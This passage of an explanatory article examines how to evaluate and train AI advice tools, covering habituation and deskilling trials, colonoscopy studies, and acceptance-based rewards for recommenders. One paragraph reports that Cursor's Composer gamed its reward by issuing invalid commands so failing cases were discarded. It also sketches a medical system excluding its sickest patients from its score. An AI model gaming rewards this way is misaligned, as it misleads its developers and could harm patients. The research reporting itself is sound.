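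A stronger model could fix some of these failures. The American and Kenyan trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models, so better advice may now be available. Better advice would help most where clinicians follow advice without being able to tell good from bad, as in Nigeria. It would help less where clinicians disregard the advice or where the recommended care doesn't work. For kidney injury, researchers could test the care directly by randomly assigning patients to receive the recommended measures, whether or not a doctor responds to an alert. If those patients did no better than the others, a more accurate alert for the same measures would be unlikely to help.

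## How adherence changes with repeated exposure

In the Kenyan clinics, AI Consult's alerts had more effect after Penda coached clinicians and made the tool faster. People can also respond differently to advice simply because they have seen more of it. They may learn when a tool is reliable, stop checking its answers, or lose patience with its false alarms. Earlier advice can affect their decisions in cases where the tool is hidden.

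This carry-over is a problem for trials that randomize case by case. Writing a person's decision as D(1) or D(0) assumes that it depends only on whether they see advice on that case, but it may also depend on what they saw on earlier cases.

### When half the cases have advice

Suppose doctors working alone decide correctly in 70% of cases. When a tool disagrees with the doctor's own choice, the tool is right 80% of the time. At first, its advice changes 10% of decisions. Per 100 cases, that corrects 8 errors and creates 2, so accuracy rises to 76%. As doctors come to rely on the tool more, its advice changes 20% of decisions among those used to seeing it half the time and 30% among those used to seeing it every time.

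| Advice on the doctor's earlier cases | Accuracy without advice on this case | Accuracy with advice on this case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| A random half | 70% | 82% |
| All | 70% | 88% |

A trial that showed advice on a random half of each doctor's cases would produce the figures in the middle row, a gain of 12 percentage points, but a hospital that showed advice on every case would gain 18. The trial's estimate is correct for a hospital that permanently hides half the advice, which few hospitals would do.

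Loss of skill biases the estimate in the other direction. Suppose doctors' accuracy without advice falls to 67% if they are used to seeing advice half the time, and to 64% if they are used to seeing it every time. The trial then gives a gain of 15 points, which is closer to 18 only because two errors partly cancel. If doctors lost skill in this way but did not come to rely more on the tool, so that their accuracy with advice stayed at 76%, the trial would give a gain of 9 points when the true gain was 6.

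### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to separate these changes. Let D(h, z) be the decision a person would make with history h and display z. The history is 1 if the person had advice on every earlier case and 0 if they never had any. The last column uses the example with lost skill.

| Effect | Average of | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Y(D(1, 1)) − Y(D(0, 0)) | 88 − 70 = 18 |
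| Immediate | Y(D(0, 1)) − Y(D(0, 0)) | 76 − 70 = 6 |
| Habituation | Y(D(1, 1)) − Y(D(0, 1)) | 88 − 76 = 12 |
| Skilling | Y(D(1, 0)) − Y(D(0, 0)) | 64 − 70 = −6 |

The global effect compares constant use of the tool with never having had it. A hospital needs to know this effect before adopting the tool. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because Y(D(0, 1)) cancels when we add them. The skilling effect is separate and matters when the tool fails or when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

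A global effect of 3 points could be an immediate loss of 4 that has improved by 7, or an immediate gain of 10 that has shrunk by 7. In the first case, people needed time to learn the tool, so a hospital could let them practise before they use it on patients. In the second, the benefit is fading and could disappear. People may be ignoring good advice or accepting bad advice, and we can't tell which from the two effects alone. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Adherence records would also help, since adherence should fall if people are ignoring the tool and rise if they are deferring to it.

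Researchers can also use the effects to separate habituation from other changes over time. Suppose a tool's global effect is 6 points in January and 18 in June. If doctors who first receive the tool in June immediately gain 10 points, then 8 points of the 12-point increase came from habituation and 4 came from something else, such as a different mix of patients.

### Staggered starts and stops

Measuring all four effects requires people with different histories of access to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns some people to always have the tool and others never to have it. The rest either start without it and gain it at a randomly assigned time, or start with it and lose it. The immediate effect is estimated by comparing people who have just gained the tool with those who have not yet had it. The skilling effect is estimated by comparing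 people who have just lost the tool with that same group who have not yet had it.

The drawback is that each group is small. For 100 doctors and five periods, the researchers' formula assigns about 12 doctors to always have the tool, 15 never to have it, 42 to gain it and 30 to lose it. In the last period, only the 27 doctors in the first two groups help to measure the global effect. A simpler trial that assigned every doctor to always or never have the tool would use all 100. Only 7 to 9 doctors lose the tool in any one period, so each estimate of the skilling effect would be very imprecise.

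Wang and Baiocchi compare their design with case-by-case randomization under three models of how people change. The errors below follow from their formulas for a long trial in which half the cases have advice and the tool is right 80% of the time. The last column comes from their simulations. Both the errors and the last column use the strongest carry-over they simulated.

| Model | How people change | Error in the case-by-case estimate | Decision-makers needed for the double wedge to be more accurate |
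|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follow the tool more, whether or not it is right | −6 points | About 175 |
| Alert fatigue | Follow it less after seeing mistakes | +1.2 points | About 5,800 |
| Calibrated reliance | Follow it more when it is right and less when it is wrong | −10 points | Fewer than the smallest number tested |

The error from alert fatigue is largest when a tool is right 75% of the time, because people lose less by ignoring a less accurate tool, and a more accurate tool causes less fatigue.

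With a quarter as much carry-over, the double wedge would need about 3,700 decision-makers to be more accurate than a case-by-case trial under automation bias. Few trials are that large, so a case-by-case trial can come closer to the global effect on average, even though it is biased. But the case-by-case trial can't measure the other three effects without further assumptions. Researchers who need only the global effect can avoid the bias more easily by randomizing people to always or never have the tool.

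The same paper reviews 274 randomized trials from articles published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 examined whether people's responses changed with exposure or whether effects persisted after the advice stopped. In 52 trials, researchers randomized individual decisions, so carry-over from one decision to the next directly threatens the results. Another 189 randomized people, but the median across the trials was only 28 decisions per person, so many of them probably measured early use. The count of 51 is approximate because the AI tool Elicit first assessed each trial, and the researcher who checked its work changed 36 of its answers to this question.

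### Judges who respond to the experiment

The design of an experiment can change how people respond to advice. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model judges who want to treat defendants consistently. A judge who sees risk scores for only some defendants may disregard them all. In a second model, judges respond less to predictions as they see more high-risk ones, and in a third, as they see more mistakes. The cutoff for calling someone high-risk and the choice of algorithm could therefore affect how judges treat later recommendations.

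A trial with two identical judges could show both of them the score in half of their cases, or show it to one judge in every case and never to the other. Suppose that following every recommendation would raise detention by 30 percentage points, and that judges who always see the score are 40 percentage points more likely to follow it than judges who rarely do. The first design then understates the effect of showing the score in every case by 6 percentage points (½ × 0.4 × 30). If seeing high-risk predictions instead makes judges less responsive, to the same degree, and half of the predictions are high-risk, the first design overstates the effect by 3 percentage points. The second design avoids both errors, but it would need many more than two judges because real judges differ.

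Raji and Liu also simulated such judges using the Dane County data. Changing how often each judge saw the PSA altered its estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Because the simulated judges behave as the models assume, the results show only how much carry-over could matter.

Imai and colleagues checked for carry-over in the trial by testing whether the judge's decisions depended on the order of cases with and without the PSA, and found no evidence that they did. But as Raji and Liu point out, this test would miss any effect of the overall share of cases with the PSA, which was about half throughout. The judge might therefore have responded differently to the PSA if every case had included it.

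### Losing skill in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

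| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study did not randomize when the centres introduced AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

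The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can affect detection, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about the study, describe it as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

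In one of those letters, which shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying interpretation, suggesting that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They still recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

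| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors seemed to keep some of their gain, but it almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The three with the lowest initial rates performed few colonoscopies in the last period, which raised the group's overall rate. They had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points lower to 3 points higher, so a moderate decline is possible.

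The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline in detecting very small growths.

Other evidence is more encouraging but no more conclusive. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study at one centre in which detection without AI did not decline, and improved among doctors who were already good at it, though doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found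 direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

### Choosing a baseline

In the Polish data, the AI's apparent effect depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the AI was introduced, though chance could explain the second difference after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy because using it had made doctors worse at working without it. Zhou points out that checking this would require knowing whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had also been using it.

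A hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool should compare it with doctors who have never used it, but before switching one off, it needs to know how its current doctors would perform without it and how quickly they would recover any lost skill. If the Polish decline was real and temporary, detection without the AI would at first be 2.9 points lower than with it, then 3.1 points higher once doctors had recovered.

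Once everyone uses a tool, a hospital can no longer measure what its doctors would have done if they had never had it. Recording their decisions for a few months before the tool arrives would help, but patients and working conditions can change, as they did in Poland. Keeping a randomly chosen group of doctors without the tool is more reliable.

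## Training a recommender on outcomes that people partly determined

Developers can use the records of a deployed system to train its next version. They turn each record into a reward, a number the system learns to increase during training. If the reward is wrong, the system can learn to recommend what people were going to do anyway.

### Acceptance, outcomes and added value

Suppose a hospital's software gives advice X for one group of patients and advice Y for another. Doctors follow X in 90% of cases, but would have done the same thing in 85% of cases without the advice. In this group, 80% of patients would do well without the advised action, and the action raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points. Doctors follow Y in 40% of cases, and would have done the same thing in 10% of cases without the advice. In this group, 50% of patients would do well without the advised action,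 and the action raises the chance by 10 points.

| Reward | Advice X | Advice Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice accepted | 90% | 40% |
| Success rate after acceptance | 85% | 60% |
| Effect of following, credited to every acceptance | 4.5 points | 4 points |
| Effect of showing | 0.25 points | 3 points |

Showing X changes 5% of decisions, so it adds 0.25 points on average (5% × 5). Showing Y changes 30% and adds 3 points. Yet X scores higher on the other three rewards. Its success rate after acceptance is higher because its patients were healthier to begin with. The reward in the third row removes that advantage by counting only the true benefit of the action, but X still gets credit for the 85% of cases in which doctors needed no advice.

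Rewarding the recommender for outcomes in every case, whether or not doctors followed the advice, would remove the bias from selective adherence. But X would still look better (84.5% against 54%) because its patients are healthier. This reward works only for comparing different advice on similar patients, when the advice each doctor sees is chosen at random.

### Rewarding the difference from withheld advice

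A developer can estimate the effect of showing by withholding some advice at random and silently recording what the software would have recommended. The reward for one case is then

Z(Y − m) ÷ p − (1 − Z)(Y − m) ÷ (1 − p)

where Z is 1 if the doctor saw the advice, Y is the outcome, p is the probability of showing the advice, and m is a prediction of the outcome made beforehand. Good outcomes count in favour of the advice when doctors see it and against it when they don't. The average reward equals the effect of showing. Subtracting m leaves that average unchanged but reduces the noise.

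The rewards are still noisy. If the software hides advice Y half the time, 54% of patients do well when it is shown and 51% when it is hidden. Each reward is close to +1 or −1, while the average is 0.03. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect of Y, developers need about 4,300 patients in each group. For X, they need about 330,000. A few dozen cases are enough to show that doctors accept X more often than Y, which helps explain why developers like acceptance as a signal.

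Withholding good advice also leads to fewer good outcomes, about 130 fewer in the test of Y with half of the advice hidden. Hiding only 10% would reduce that loss to about 70, but the hospital would need nearly three times as many patients in total for the same precision. The software could keep withholding a small share of its advice indefinitely, although doctors may respond differently when they see advice only some of the time.

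Outcomes may also arrive after the recommender has changed. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor can release an updated version every five hours, partly because users usually respond to an edit within an hour. If a hospital updated its software that often and the outcome took 30 days to observe, each result would come from a version 144 updates old. The hospital could reweight old records to estimate how a new version would perform, but the estimate becomes less precise as the versions diverge.

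Some medical systems have only a late outcome to learn from. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a language model that proposes treatments and a separate model that helps choose among them. The second model learns from the patient's final hospital outcome, scored as +1 or −1, and applies that score to earlier decisions, discounted by 1% per step. A single score therefore covers every decision in a patient's treatment. The system also learns from clinicians' past treatments, not from the effect of showing them advice.

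### Products that learn from acceptance

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *a*, the expected reward for a suggestion is *a* − 0.25, so the model learns to make suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

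Cursor assumed a reward of zero for showing nothing and did not measure how programmers did without the suggestion. With a threshold of 50% instead of 25%, the same kind of reward would train the hospital's software to keep showing X and stop showing Y.

The version of Tab that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions, which is useful if they distract programmers.

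GitHub uses acceptance to help choose among models. It trains its "next edit suggestions" with another AI model as the grader, then compares the best candidates in randomized tests with users. The last column below multiplies the first two changes together:

| 2025 release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
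| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The November release had the largest rise in the acceptance rate, but programmers seem to have accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. They also hid suggestions less often, so the release may well have been an improvement. But these tests compared one model with another, and GitHub doesn't describe a group that saw no suggestions.

Rejections can also be hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's approach, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer reads the suggestion and then types the same code, it still counts as rejected, even though it may have influenced them. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) examines 9,370 suggestions that customer-support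 staff rejected over four days. It attributes 37.2% of the rejections to personal preferences or optional steps.

More detailed feedback can help explain why a person rejected a recommendation. The system in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) shows support staff two possible replies and asks which they prefer, whether they will use it and what information is missing. But their answers don't show what they would have written without the suggestions.

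### When acceptance is evidence of quality

People often accept advice because it is good, so acceptance can be a useful signal of its quality. This signal is most reliable when people can judge the advice immediately and would benefit from it even if it didn't change their decision. Code completion often meets both conditions, because a programmer can usually tell whether a short suggestion is what they meant to write, and accepting it saves typing.

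Acceptance is much weaker evidence when people can't tell good advice from bad. In the Nigerian clinics, health workers followed helpful and unhelpful suggestions at almost the same rate. Helpful suggestions made up 60% of the two kinds combined and 62% of those followed. A model trained on the workers' acceptances would have learned almost nothing about which suggestions were good.

Even when people judge well, acceptance rates rank recommendations correctly only if people would have made the recommended decisions about equally often without the advice, and if each decision the advice changes brings a similar benefit. Doctors could be right every time they accept recommendation X or Y, and acceptance rates could still favour X even when Y helps patients more.

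Training can also weaken the link between acceptance and quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimized its Copilot tool for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. That is a better test of a suggestion's usefulness, though code that the programmer would have written anyway is especially likely to stay.

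A developer could test whether acceptance is a good substitute by withholding a small share of each kind of advice. If the kinds that people accept most also have the largest effects when shown, the developer could train on acceptance and repeat the test occasionally.

### Language models trained on later outcomes

Composer is trained on how people respond after it edits their code. In a randomized comparison of models, the newly trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These measures are better evidence of usefulness than an immediate click, but they don't show what programmers would have achieved without Composer.

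Cursor also found that Composer exploited gaps in its reward. Cursor originally discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it faced no penalty for code it didn't write. A medical system could similarly exploit a reward that counts patients' outcomes only when doctors accept its advice. For the sickest patients, it could give advice that doctors would reject, which would raise its score by excluding those patients' outcomes.

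Meta used data on which ad texts had attracted more clicks to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers compared different texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and targeting criteria. They then randomly gave 34,849 advertisers either AdLlama or an older model. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 13%), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Since both groups had an AI model, the experiment doesn't show how much either model helped compared with no suggestions.

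AdLlama's training does not account for whether advertisers choose a text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version could multiply a text's click rate by the chance that advertisers choose it. That would penalize texts that advertisers never use, but it could also favour texts close to what they would have written themselves, which is the problem with X. The researchers used clicks because purchases, the real goal, were too rare to give a clear signal.

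Other researchers do reward the difference from a baseline, but they estimate it with models. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a language model that helps an advertising system find and rank ads. The language model's reward depends on how well the system performs, on measures such as predicted clicks, with and without the model's output.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find information that an existing recommendation has missed. In one task, an AI uses an X-ray to estimate the chance that a patient has a heart problem. The language model then reads the radiologist's report and picks out findings that would improve on the best decision possible from that estimate alone. Suppose a doctor should act when the risk is above 50%. The model gets no reward for a finding that raises the estimate from 30% to 40%, because the decision stays the same. It gets a reward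 for one that raises the estimate to 60% if the patient does have the problem. It also gets a reward for reporting nothing when there is nothing useful to add. These rewards assume an ideal decision-maker, but a real doctor may already know the finding or ignore it.

| System | Signal | What it measures | Comparison without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted or rejected | Whether programmers want a suggestion | None described |
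| GitHub's next edit suggestions | An AI's grades, then acceptance in tests | Judged quality and demand | None described |
| Composer | Users' later responses | Whether edits last and satisfy users | None described |
| AdLlama | Clicks on past ads | Which text attracts more clicks | None; the control group had another model |
| *AdNanny* | Ad-system performance | Improvement on the existing system | Yes, but estimated by models |
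| Guo and colleagues | Value of the best decision | What a finding adds to a recommendation | Yes, but for an ideal decision-maker |

### When the best decision is not the best advice

A system can also do harm by assuming that people will follow all of its advice. Suppose a standard drug works for 75% of patients. A new drug works for 80% if the doctor lowers the dose after a week, but for only 40% otherwise. Without advice, doctors prescribe the standard drug, and they don't know to lower the dose of the new one. The best plan is to use the new drug and lower the dose. But if doctors follow each recommendation independently with the same probability, recommending that plan gives these results:

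| Chance of following each recommendation | Patients for whom treatment works |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 75.9% |
| 70% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 0% | 75% |

The software should recommend the standard drug unless doctors follow each recommendation more than 87.5% of the time. At lower rates, recommending the new drug would leave too many patients on the wrong dose of it.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this problem for sequences of decisions. In their model, what people actually do is a mixture:

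actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and the adherence level θ is the probability that a person follows the recommendation instead of their usual policy. The researchers prove that recommending the policy that would be best under full adherence can be arbitrarily worse than giving no advice. An algorithm that accounts for θ never does worse than giving no advice, if the model is right. It replaces the consequences of each recommended action with the average consequences of what people would actually do, then solves the problem in the usual way.

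The effect of ignoring partial adherence depends on what people do when they don't follow the advice. In a simulated treatment problem, the loss was up to 6.5% of the achievable result when this baseline was always a low dose. It was at most 1% with a medium dose and almost zero with a high dose.

In the basic model, every recommendation has the same chance of being followed, so partial adherence doesn't change the best advice for separate one-step decisions. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider people who are more willing to make small changes. If patients follow a strict diet 10% of the time and gain 10 points when they do, recommending it adds 1 point on average. Recommending a milder diet that they follow 50% of the time, for a gain of 4 points, adds 2.

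Estimating θ requires knowing the baseline, because adherence can't be observed when the advice matches what the person would have done anyway. For X, 15% of doctors would not have taken the action without the advice, and the advice changes the decisions of 5%, so θ is one third. For Y, 90% would not have taken the action without the advice, and it changes the decisions of 30%, so θ is also one third. Doctors respond equally to both pieces of advice, although they accept X more than twice as often.

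The model assumes that whether people depart from the advice is unrelated to information that only they have. If doctors reject the new drug mainly for patients who would do badly on it, the software could be too cautious about recommending it.

### Learning from mistakes or from randomized advice

McLaughlin and Spiess propose two ways to design recommendations that account for how people respond to them. The first, learning from mistakes, uses records of unassisted decisions to find cases where people would often have done better by choosing differently.

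In the earlier example of 100 applicants with identical test results, an algorithm working alone would recommend hiring everyone. But only 2 of the 25 applicants the manager rejects are good, and only 7 of the 75 the manager hires are bad. The manager makes too few mistakes in either group to justify recommending the opposite decision, so the algorithm should make no recommendation.

How many mistakes are enough depends on when people comply. McLaughlin and Spiess use κ for the minimum ratio between the chance that people comply when their own decision is wrong and the chance when it is right. If both kinds of hiring mistake are equally costly, the algorithm should consider advising the opposite when the share of mistakes reaches

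1 ÷ (1 + κ)

The threshold is 50% if κ is 1 and 25% if κ is 3. If advice against hiring and advice to hire both pass, the algorithm gives the one with the larger guaranteed gain.

In the hiring experiment, unassisted participants made many mistakes about applicants with personality type E. They rejected and hired many of the wrong people, as 53% of those they rejected were good and 36% of those they hired were bad. When κ is 1, the method recommends hiring type E applicants. When κ is above about 4, it recommends rejecting them, as the most successful algorithm in the experiment did. But the right value of κ can't be determined from records of unassisted decisions. The method also assumes that the system doesn't make people's own decisions worse when it gives no advice or they ignore its advice. And it requires knowing how each case would have turned out under either decision, which selective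 labels often prevent.

In the second method, the designer randomly assigns cases to several recommendation rules, one of which can be to give no advice, and keeps the advice with the best average outcome for each type of case. Those outcomes already reflect people's compliance, so the designer doesn't have to guess κ. But in the hiring experiment, this method didn't choose the best of the algorithms tested, probably because participants' responses to a recommendation depended on which rule produced it.

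A designer could use both methods, starting with past mistakes to find promising advice and then randomly withholding that advice to test whether it helps.
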